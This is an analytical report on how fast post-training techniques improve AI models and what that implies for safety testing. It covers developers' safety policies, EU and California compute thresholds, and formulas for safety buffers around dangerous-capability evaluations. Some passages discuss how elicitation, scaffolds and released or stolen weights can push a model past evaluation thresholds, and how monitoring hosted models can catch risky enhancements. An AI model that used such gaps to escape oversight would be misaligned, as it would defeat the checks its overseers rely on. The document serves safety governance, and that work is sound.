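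Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption about experiments contestable, but their data don't test it. They found that METR's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with training compute, on log scales, within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The pattern held over about four orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show where better methods come from.

Estimates of the combined growth rate range from 10x to 35x a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses 10x for recent growth in effective training compute. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gets 16x by multiplying 3.5x for compute by 4.5x for algorithms. Anthropic's figure is 35x.

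### What is left for post-training

A different approach is to start from an estimate of all software progress and remove the part that comes from pre-training. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed that software progress, including post-training, is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He says his guess might change from day to day.

Ho believes progress is fast mainly because different methods mostly give estimates of several-fold a year. As an example, he notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. Converting that gain into compute, using the scores of older GPT models, gives 2x to 5x a year. This supports "several-fold" better than it supports 10x.

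He also raises a difficulty for his own number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two models' designs don't look different enough for that. Ho suggests that better data, and methods whose gains grow with scale, make up much of the difference, but he isn't sure that the numbers add up. (He also suspects that progress has sped up recently, in which case 10x wouldn't apply to all six years.)

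Dividing Ho's figure by an estimate of pre-training efficiency gives a remainder for post-training:

| All software | Pre-training efficiency | Remainder for post-training | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3x | 3.3x | 0.52 |
| 10x | 6x | 1.7x | 0.22 |
| 2x (low end) | 3x | 0.7x | −0.18 |
| 50x (high end) | 3x | 17x | 1.22 |

The first row is very close to Anthropic's 3x, but the agreement is weak evidence because Ho knew Anthropic's figure when he made his guess. His guess is also meant to describe recent progress, while the 3x for pre-training describes 2012 to 2023. In the second row, the 6x already includes much of the post-training progress that the division is supposed to isolate, so 1.7x is too low if the other inputs are right. The third row would mean that post-training makes models worse every year. This calculation can show only that a post-training rate of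 2x or 3x a year is compatible with the other estimates, as are many other rates.

The remainder also excludes the effect of larger reinforcement-learning runs, because Ho counts post-training compute as training compute. A remainder of 3.3x would therefore cover only better methods. Measuring the methods properly would require knowing how much compute each developer puts into post-training, and Ho says there isn't enough public data on this to work out a reliable trend.

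Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrives at a smaller remainder. He estimates that algorithmic progress is about 4.5x a year on useful tasks and somewhat under 3x a year in predicting text. That leaves at least 1.5x a year for everything that improves performance on tasks without improving text prediction. This includes reinforcement learning and scaffolds, but also a better mix of pre-training data, so the 1.5x isn't purely post-training either. Greenblatt says he eyeballed the 4.5x from recent gains and would be sympathetic to much higher numbers.

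### Software's share of progress

Forecasters often ask what share of AI progress comes from software and what share from compute. On a log scale, if software improves by a factor of s a year and compute grows by a factor of c,

software's share = log s / (log s + log c)

At Anthropic's rates of 2.8x for pre-training efficiency and 4.2x for compute, software's share is 42%. Including the informal 3x for post-training raises it to 60%. Software is therefore the larger contributor only if the 3x is included, and Anthropic published that figure without any reasoning.

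Eli Lifland collected several estimates of this share in May 2025:

| Estimate | Software's share | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study of text prediction | 5 to 40% | Excluded |
| Epoch AI's website | 35% | Excluded |
| Anson Ho's informal estimate | About 50% | Included |
| Ryan Greenblatt's rates | About 50% | Included |
| Lifland's own best guess | 55% | Partly included |

The share in the 2024 study falls to 5–15% for the years after the Transformer, but Ho, its first author, doesn't consider the fall robust.

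As Lifland understands it, Ho's estimate of 50% for software's share is higher than Epoch's 35% mainly because Ho allowed for post-training. If compute grows 4.5x a year, a 35% share means software improves about 2.2x a year, and a 50% share means 4.5x. Ho was therefore adding roughly a factor of 2 a year for post-training, less than Anthropic's 3x. With his later guess of 10x a year for software and 5x for compute, the same calculation gives software a 59% share, with an 80% interval of 30% to 71%.

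Lifland's 55% is higher for another reason. He first estimated software progress at about 4x a year, then raised the estimate to 6.3x to allow for methods that save more compute at larger scales. Only some of the evidence behind the 4x figure reflected post-training.

These estimates are all judgements or fits to benchmark data. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) instead measured how fast people finished consulting, data analysis and management tasks using different models. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with a 6.3% reduction in task time. The study attributes 58% of the yearly efficiency gain to compute and 42% to algorithms and other software improvements.

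The 42% is probably too low, because the study attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute and only the remainder to software. It also found no statistically clear gain on tasks that required several steps with tools, where one might have expected recent post-training to help most. But that could reflect how people used the models as much as what the models could do.

### Is post-training now the fastest?

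Greenblatt thought in 2025 that more reinforcement learning looked like it had better returns than more pre-training. He argued that OpenAI probably built o3 on GPT-4.1, which isn't much better than GPT-4o, the model behind o1. If so, most of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from reinforcement learning. He also believed that a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods wouldn't be much worse than o3. Ho similarly points out that capabilities improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute.

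Gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be roughly converted into the table's units. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Suppose those 6 points came from compute growing 5x a year and pre-training efficiency growing 3x, which is 15x in total, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude then corresponds to about 5.1 points, so the extra 8 points a year are equivalent to 1.57 orders of magnitude, or 37x a year. If the 6 points came from compute alone, the extra 8 are equivalent to 0.93 orders of magnitude, or almost 9x a year.

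Both results are above compute's 0.70. At 5.1 points per order of magnitude, the 4.7-point jump at o1-preview's release converts to about 8x. This is close to the 10x that Ho and Berg estimated by a different method, which gives some support to the conversion.

However, the 9x to 37x rate is better read as covering everything that has changed since reasoning models appeared, including longer thinking, better data and any faster growth in pre-training efficiency. The ECI also leans towards maths and programming. Post-training may well have been the fastest of the three on such tasks since late 2024, but a good part of the gain came from using more inference compute.

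Mertens and colleagues conclude the opposite, crediting compute with 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They also break down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, both top models, by source. They measure it in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers (after correcting for guessing).

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
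| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the improvement. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute looks wrong. It uses a website's estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, while Bengio and colleagues, writing in 2026, said only that the largest runs had passed 10^26. If the true figure is a tenth of the study's, compute's contribution falls by 0.8, to about 2.1, and the negative entry shrinks to about −0.5. Compute would still be by far the largest item. The conclusion also held when the researchers dropped every model whose compute figure came from that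 website.

The study can't show whether this still holds for reasoning models. The researchers excluded ten of them, including o1, because there was no data on how much compute those models used for thinking. When the ten were included, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before the release of o3, GPT-5 and later models.

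Much of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing different periods and different models. The rest is partly about how to classify gains. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and the resulting gain could equally be called post-training progress or compute scaling.

### Steps or a steady rate

Post-training may have no steady rate to compare. The two steps that stand out are instruction tuning, which turned base models into usable assistants and arrived with InstructGPT in early 2022, and reasoning training, which arrived with o1-preview in September 2024. METR's experiment on GPT-4 suggests that OpenAI's post-training produced a gain of very roughly 10x over the base model, and Ho and Berg also estimate a gain of about 10x from reasoning training.

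A one-time gain can be converted into almost any yearly rate, depending on the period chosen. A single 10x gain is 10x a year averaged over one year, 3.2x over two years and 1.8x over four. One such gain every two and a half years, the time between InstructGPT and o1-preview, would average 2.5x a year. That isn't far from Anthropic's 3x, but the gain would have been much smaller in most years and much larger in a few.

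The best argument for steadiness is that overall progress has looked smooth. Greenblatt calls recent progress somewhat bumpy because of the shift to reinforcement learning and reasoning, yet he finds METR's time horizon surprisingly smooth over the same period. He suggests that many separate improvements average out, as they seem to in other industries. He may be right about the total, but post-training itself could still be unsteady, because developers can move researchers and compute from pre-training to post-training when post-training yields larger gains. Progress from pre-training would then slow while progress from post-training sped up, and the total could stay smooth.

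The data don't clearly favour jumps either. Epoch AI found that several smooth curves predicted recent progress nearly as well as a jump did. If there was a jump, faster improvement followed it, partly from running the new kind of training at larger and larger scale. Rapid growth can therefore follow a jump in methods for a few years, and look like a steady rate until the compute for it runs short.

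## How do developers' policies and laws allow for later post-training gains?

A developer can't test a model with post-training techniques that haven't been developed yet. It can allow for later gains by repeating the tests at set intervals or by leaving a safety buffer. Early safety policies included numbers for both, but developers have since dropped many of those numbers. European rules address the same problem mostly without numbers.

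### Anthropic's 6x buffer

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public safety commitments, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, and each higher level requires stricter security and controls. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2 and promised to test for signs of level 3, which covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

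Anthropic planned to run new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also run them every three months, "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". The three-month schedule was necessary because Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as a model's error in predicting text. A better scaffold doesn't change that error, even if it lets the model do much more.

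Anthropic also aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute between the level at which its tests give a warning and the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A model that just misses the warning level in one round of tests may have four times as much effective compute by the next, leaving a further 1.5x before the dangerous level. Anthropic wanted this extra room so that training could continue during the tests. It added that higher safety levels might need a more conservative buffer because of the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation techniques.

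A model met Anthropic's definition of level 3 if it could do the dangerous things immediately, or after post-training that cost "less than 1% of the total training cost". Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would fit within that limit. But Anthropic counted only the best techniques it knew of at the time. It acknowledged a small risk that later improvements could enable a stolen level 3 model to survive and spread, and it found the size of those improvements difficult to estimate.

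It's also unclear how Anthropic could have checked that the buffer was 6x. For autonomy, it planned to give the model ten tries at each of several tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten counted as a pass, because a model that succeeds occasionally can probably be improved easily. Passing half the tasks would trigger the warning. Anthropic said this 50% threshold was conservative and implemented the safety buffer, but gave no calculation linking 50% to 6x.

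### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests weren't explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer, so the company had relied on observations and rough predictions.

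Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But by Davidson and colleagues' range of estimates, omitting step-by-step prompting could use up anywhere from a little of a 6x buffer to all of it.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but doubled the three-month interval. Anthropic would now run a full assessment when "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". According to the changelog, the three-month deadline had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Anthropic measured this trigger in calendar time because, it wrote, "we do not yet have a metric" for the effect of such improvements.

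Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer and the 1% allowance. Instead, it had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". An enhancement was widely accessible if it was available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic included this margin in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning service, or stole it in the months after testing.

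Testers also had to match what a realistic attacker could do with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They had to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next full assessment. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

This describes the problem better than a fixed multiple does, because attackers' budgets vary and so do the gains from each technique. It is harder for outsiders to check, though. They could ask Anthropic to demonstrate a 6x buffer (which the company couldn't do in one domain), but reasonable people can disagree about which advances would count as surprising.

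### Where the estimate of 3x a year comes from

In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that "the impact of post training enhancements is a further 3 x/year (informal estimate)". The footnote links to sources for the compute and algorithm rates, but Anthropic gave no source or reasoning for the post-training rate.

Anthropic used the estimate to define a threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, not to set its testing interval or a buffer. A model would cross that threshold if effective compute grew as much in one year as it did in an average two-year period between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic squared its combined rate of 35x a year to get a threshold of roughly 1,000x.

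Without the informal estimate, average growth would be about 12x a year, or about 140x over two years. The estimate multiplies one year's growth by 3 and two years' growth by 9, so it accounts for most of the gap between 140x and the stated threshold. Anthropic didn't explain how it arrived at the estimate.

Later versions don't rely on the 3x in the same way. Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years' progress in one year but gave no yearly factor. In Version 3.4's example of a doubled rate, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a normal year, for a combined 9x, and a year at double the rate brings 81x. The example has no separate term for post-training, but it is only an illustration and doesn't show that Anthropic has changed its estimate.

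### Regular reports instead of numerical triggers

Two revisions in 2025 dealt with other parts of the policy, such as new capability thresholds and protection against insiders. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) rewrote the policy, and it has no trigger based on a multiple of effective compute and no numerical safety buffer. Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. These reports must include evaluations, safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk.

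Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For certain internal models, it has 30 days to complete the analysis after determining that they could pose significantly greater risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, keeps this approach with some changes to which models need the analysis.

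The extra analysis depends on a more capable model, so a new technique that outsiders apply to an old model wouldn't clearly trigger it. The next regular report could cover the technique, but Anthropic doesn't promise to rerun every old test. Version 3.4 also allows a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the latest public assessment could be about seven months out of date by then. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) under the new system in August.

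Anthropic has also changed how it responds to a bad result. Under version 1.0, if it turned out that a deployed model could pass the danger tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delays only in particular competitive situations, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Faster post-training progress could therefore lead to a more worrying report without automatically triggering a pause.

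### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI started with the most frequent compute trigger. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests as often as needed to catch a non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. OpenAI planned to test both base models and versions fine-tuned for the kind of misuse in question.

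The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework replaced the doubling rule with a judgement about each deployment. OpenAI had to apply the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards didn't cover. Examples included letting customers fine-tune an existing model, releasing a model's parameters, and making incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains.

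In that version, OpenAI also treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It says it accounts for this uncertainty in its decisions, but gives no formula or margin for doing so.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was closer to Anthropic's first policy. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned to design "early warning" tests that would leave an adequate buffer before a model reached a critical capability level, its term for a dangerous threshold.

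The February 2025 version dropped the sixfold and three-month figures but kept the early warnings. Google DeepMind said it might test more often, or change the score that triggers a warning, if progress made the buffer seem inadequate. Adjusting the buffer to the rate of progress is sensible, but it requires measuring that rate. A third version, in September 2025, extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

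The table shows how the commitments changed.

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Allowance for later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute | 3 months | Buffer of 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x effective compute | No fixed interval | No numerical margin |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Buffer without a number |
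| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute | 6 months of accumulated techniques | No threshold crossed without "surprising advances" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No fixed multiple | No fixed interval | Adjustable buffer without a number |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed multiple | No fixed interval | Test result treated as a lower bound |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed multiple | Report every 3 to 6 months | No numerical margin |

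### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. Those that sign it must define in advance the level of risk they would accept, with a safety margin.

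The margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that testers failed to draw out everything the model could do. Post-training creates both uncertainties. The Code sets no minimum margin, but each developer has to choose a margin appropriate for the risk and explain its choice.

The Code requires elicitation in full evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art methods and to match both the abilities of realistic misusers and the way people will use the model. Between full evaluations, developers run lighter tests at points they can define by elapsed time, training compute, inference compute or access to new tools.

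The Code also requires developers to update the report they file on a model if its capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months, which helps cover gradual changes. The first requirement works best for changes the developer makes itself, because it may never find out if someone else privately improves a downloaded model.

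### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who improves another company's model may take on legal duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published on 18 July 2025, the modifier counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

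Most known post-training uses far less than a third of the compute that trained the base model. Even Olmo 3 Think's reasoning training took about a tenth of the GPU-hours used to train its base model, and R1-Zero's share was smaller. An outside company could have done either kind of training on someone else's model without becoming the model's provider under the compute test.

A limit set as a fraction of the original model's training compute also grows with that compute. Someone could add almost 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a model that took 10^26 FLOP and stay under a one-third limit. That is more than three times the compute at which a newly trained model is presumed to have systemic risk.

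The rule exempts the many small companies that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. Making each of them responsible for the whole model would be excessive, and most fine-tuning doesn't make a model more dangerous. But a modification that greatly improves a model's hacking ability may use as little compute as one that creates a customer service chatbot, so compute can't distinguish them.

### What thresholds in training compute miss

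Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes compute used before release for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Compute thresholds can miss large post-training gains even if they count post-training compute, because a little compute can bring a large gain. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, then uses another 4% of that compute for reasoning training. The total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold. If the reasoning training brings a compute-equivalent gain of 10x, as Ho and Berg estimated for a few maths and science tests, the model performs on those tests like one trained without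 it on 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold.

Tools, prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts may improve a model without adding any training compute. Algorithmic progress adds to the problem by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. At 3x a year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^24 FLOP two years later.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results or the number of users. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Both options depend on regulators noticing the gain, so they work better for a widely used model than for an obscure modification.

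### Why regulators might keep them anyway

Training compute is one of the few relevant quantities that a developer can estimate before a model exists, using the planned numbers of parameters and training tokens. The developer can therefore know in advance that it will have to run safety tests, and can arrange security before there is a model to steal. Capability tests come later, and their results depend on how much effort the testers put in.

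Compute is also easier to verify than capability. A regulator can check a developer's reported figure against the number of chips it used and how long it used them. The count can be wrong, especially when training has several stages, but two inspectors should agree much more closely on a FLOP count than on whether testers had found the best scaffold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using training compute as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination, and other evidence to determine what safeguards they need. False alarms then do little harm, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing. The filter also spares people who train small models that burden.

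If frontier models behave like the chess models that Shen and colleagues trained, large base models have more potential to improve through later post-training than small ones. That is an argument for using compute to decide which models to examine first, although this filter would still miss smaller models with unusually good post-training.

Adding other triggers to the compute threshold would catch some later post-training gains. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated techniques. A regulator could similarly require new tests after a fixed time or when a model's benchmark scores rise sharply, even if its training compute hasn't changed.

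## How large a safety buffer do the estimated rates imply?

A test for dangerous capabilities shows what a model can do with the techniques the testers used. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find techniques that make the model more capable. Testers should use the best techniques available, and developers should start protective measures, such as restricting access, at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. If the gap is wide enough, the model will stay below the dangerous level even after others improve it.

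Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. The model may have seen the questions during training, or a written test may leave out the practical difficulties of causing harm. Such errors would reduce the need for a buffer, but a developer can't count on them.

Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for how large the safety buffer should be. The estimated rates of post-training progress can be used to calculate one, but the result is only as reliable as those rates.

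### Calculating the buffer

For a model whose parameters don't change, the buffer B has to be at least

B = h × g^t

Here g is the factor by which new post-training techniques improve the model each year, measured as a compute-equivalent gain, and t is the number of years until the next test, including the time it takes to run that test and act on the result. The factor h accounts for capability that current techniques could elicit but the testers missed. If they missed nothing, h is 1.

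When h is 1, a buffer lasts log B / log g years. The table uses Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year and Lifland and colleagues' central and highest estimates of 10x and 40x.

| Post-training rate | Buffer for 3 months | Buffer for 6 months | Buffer for 12 months | How long a 4x buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 1.3x | 1.7x | 3x | 15 months |
| 10x a year | 1.8x | 3.2x | 10x | 7 months |
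| 40x a year | 2.5x | 6.3x | 40x | 4.5 months |

The 4x buffer is just an example. If post-training improvement is 3x a year, it would be enough for a developer that tests annually, but at 40x a year it would run out before the next test even if the developer tested every six months.

Poor elicitation during testing uses up part of the buffer from the start. If better prompts and tools would have improved the test result as much as doubling the training compute, h is 2 and a 4x buffer lasts half as long. METR's scaffolds improved GPT-4 by very roughly that much in 2024.

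The size of h also depends on how much compute an attacker can use. In the data that Lifland and colleagues collected, OpenAI's programming model code-davinci-002 solved 47% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt and 92% within 100 attempts. For an attacker who can recognise a working program, 92% is the relevant figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises a similar concern about reasoning models, which often become more capable when they use more inference compute. It scores one developer's framework 25% for how it accounts for post-training, and calls for details such as which techniques the testers used and how they forecast later gains.

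A series of new models needs a larger buffer, because growth in training compute (c) and in pre-training efficiency (a) multiplies in:

B = h × (c × a × g)^t

Anthropic's figures of 4.2x, 2.8x and 3x give a combined rate of about 35x a year. At that rate, covering six months requires a 5.9x buffer, and a 4x buffer lasts less than five months. This matters mainly to developers that test at fixed intervals. A developer that tests every new model before anyone uses it can use the smaller buffer for an unchanged model.

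The formula also allows a rough check of the 6x buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Between tests, that buffer might have had to cover a fourfold increase in effective compute plus three months of post-training progress. If post-training progress is 3x a year, the total is 4 × 1.32, or about 5.3x, which is just within the buffer, but at 10x a year the total is about 7.1x, which exceeds it.

### From compute to a test score

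Testers measure success rates rather than compute. Davidson and colleagues suggest building in the buffer by lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass. To choose those numbers, a developer needs a curve that links compute to scores. Lifland and colleagues fitted one to the HumanEval scores of eleven models, from GPT-Neo to GPT-4. On their curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.164 to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2.

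Suppose a developer considers a success rate of d dangerous. The score that should trigger protection, p, then follows from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(d / (1 − d)) − 1.164 × log₁₀ B

If d is 50%, the odds of success at the dangerous level are 1 to 1. A 4x buffer is 0.60 orders of magnitude, which lowers the log-odds by 1.164 × 0.60 = 0.70. That halves the odds to 1 to 2, so the trigger is 33%.

| Buffer | Trigger if 10% is dangerous | Trigger if 50% is dangerous | Trigger if 80% is dangerous |
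|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5% | 33% | 66% |
| 10x | 3% | 24% | 56% |
| 40x | 2% | 13% | 38% |

HumanEval is an old programming test that doesn't measure anything dangerous, so these numbers only illustrate the method. A developer would need a separate curve for each dangerous capability, and the trigger depends heavily on that curve's slope. If scores rose twice as steeply with compute, a 4x buffer below a dangerous level of 50% would put the trigger at 20% instead of 33%.

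Low success rates are also hard to measure precisely. With 100 independent attempts, a success rate of 5 to 10% has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so a tester could easily mistake a model at the 10% danger level for one near the 5% trigger.

Individual models can score far from the curve. The curve predicts a score of about 44% for PaLM's training compute, but PaLM scored 26%, the predicted score for a model with a fifth of the compute. (Lifland and colleagues didn't label the curve's compute axis, so these predictions use the scale that best fits their data.) PaLM was undertrained, which probably explains some of the difference, but a fivefold error is larger than a 4x buffer.

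If Anthropic's tasks had the same slope as HumanEval, the 50% trigger and 6x buffer in its 2023 policy would put the dangerous level at about 71%. Those tasks were quite different from HumanEval, so their slope could have been much steeper or shallower.

### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that hosts its own model can test it again and restrict it, so the buffer only has to last until the next test. When a model's weights (its parameters) are public or stolen, the period the buffer must cover, t, has no limit. Covering three years of progress takes a 27x buffer if progress is 3x a year and a 1,000x buffer if it is 10x a year. Covering five years takes 243x and 100,000x.

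If gains continue at a constant rate forever, they will eventually exceed any buffer. One solution is to make the buffer large enough to last until a date after which the model no longer adds much risk, because equally capable models will be available anyway. But this depends on what other developers do. If each developer releases a model because it expects the others to release similar ones, all of them could pass the dangerous level together.

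The other possibility is that there is a ceiling on what post-training can add to one base model. Davidson and colleagues think some techniques may bring only a one-time gain. For example, majority voting and picking the highest-rated answer are obvious ways to choose among answers, and there may be no much better way. They see more room for improvement in tools, fine-tuning data and scaffolds, and call for research on whether there is a ceiling at all. If someone could measure the ceiling for a given model, that would be the largest buffer the model could ever need.

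The only figure for a ceiling is rough and too high to help much. Lifland and colleagues put the maximum compute-equivalent gain for GPT-2 in competitive programming at less than 10,000x. At 3x a year, gains would take more than eight years to reach 10,000x. A ceiling would make releasing weights safer only if it were far below 10,000x for current models, or if the model started far below the dangerous level.

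Outsiders may also improve a downloaded model more slowly than its developer could. They usually have less compute, and METR's experience with GPT-4 suggests a gain of roughly 2x over a year. At that rate, covering three years of progress would take an 8x buffer. But outsiders can copy a major advance once someone publishes it, and DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning training.

To guard against weight theft, developers have to use the buffer to decide when strong security begins. If a developer waits to protect a model until it is dangerous, thieves may already have stolen a slightly weaker one that they can improve.

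### Sudden steps and narrow skills

An average rate is a poor guide to the buffer if progress comes in steps. For example, one 10x gain every two and a half years averages 2.5x a year, which implies a buffer of 1.6x for six months. But if nothing improves between those gains, about four out of five six-month periods would need no buffer for later gains, and the other would need a 10x buffer.

A developer that hosts its own model can deal with some of this by running extra tests when a major new technique appears. That doesn't help with released weights, and it assumes the developer hears about the technique before someone uses it to cause harm.

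HumanEval shows how a buffer can fail on a single skill. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 solved 48% of the problems with a plain prompt. If OpenAI had considered a score of 80% dangerous, a 10x buffer would have put the trigger at 56%, and the model would have passed as safe. By October, GPT-3.5 could solve 87% with the LATS scaffold. Of the three buffers in the table, only the 40x one, with its trigger at 38%, would have flagged the model in March.

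LATS used about 160 times as much inference compute, and simple retries might have already produced much of the same gain in March. So part of this failure comes from h, the capability that testers missed, rather than from seven months of progress. This case was also chosen because the gain was large. Still, an attacker can choose whichever technique works best for a particular purpose, so an average across many tasks may understate the risk.

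Narrow gains can also take little compute. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone could train a verifier, the kind of model that picks out good maths solutions, on instructions for biological experiments. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank and colleagues (2026) give AI agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to post-train a small model. The agents generally do worse than the developers' own post-training, which averages 51.1% across the benchmarks. But one agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, raised a 4-billion-parameter Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, a higher score than the official version's. That skill is harmless, and a dangerous one may be harder to add, but the result shows why each dangerous capability needs its own measurement and buffer.

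### The cost of a large buffer

A buffer makes protections start earlier, by an amount that depends on how fast new models improve. At a combined rate of 35x a year, a 4x buffer brings protections forward by about five months, a 10x buffer by eight months and a 27x buffer by eleven months. At 10x a year, the low end of the combined estimates, the same buffers bring them forward by about seven, twelve and seventeen months. Faster progress therefore means that a given buffer brings protections forward by less time, but also that it runs out sooner.

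The protective measure determines what developers and users lose in those months. Extra security or closer monitoring may cost money but still allow a release. If a developer wants to publish its model's weights, the only reliable protection may be to withhold them, which would keep useful models from researchers and small companies. If post-training progress turned out to be slow, many of those delays would have been unnecessary.

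Monitoring can partly replace a buffer. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers analyse what users send to a hosted model and what it returns, then stop risky enhancements by restricting features or limiting how often someone can use the model. Good monitoring shortens t in the formula. If post-training improves a model 10x a year, a developer that notices and responds within a month needs a buffer of 1.2x, instead of 3.2x for six months.

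This works only if the developer recognises the enhancement in time. An outside scaffold may divide a harmful task into requests that look ordinary, and a month may be long enough to do serious damage. Developers also can't monitor people who run a copy of the weights on their own computers. So monitoring helps most with hosted models, which already need the smallest buffers.

### Will past rates hold?

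All these calculations assume that progress continues at its past pace. It could slow, for example because reinforcement-learning compute can't keep growing faster than total compute. It could also speed up as AI systems do more of the research.

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the earlier pace, mostly because of AI. If post-training gains on unchanged models had sped up by the same factor, a rate of 3x a year would become 3^1.9, or about 8x, and a 4x buffer would last 8 months instead of 15. With an initial rate of 10x a year, the buffer would last less than 4 months instead of 7.

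The evidence doesn't show that post-training caused the extra progress. METR measured a series of new models, so the gains could have come from pre-training. The estimate also varies with the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under different choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's own report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

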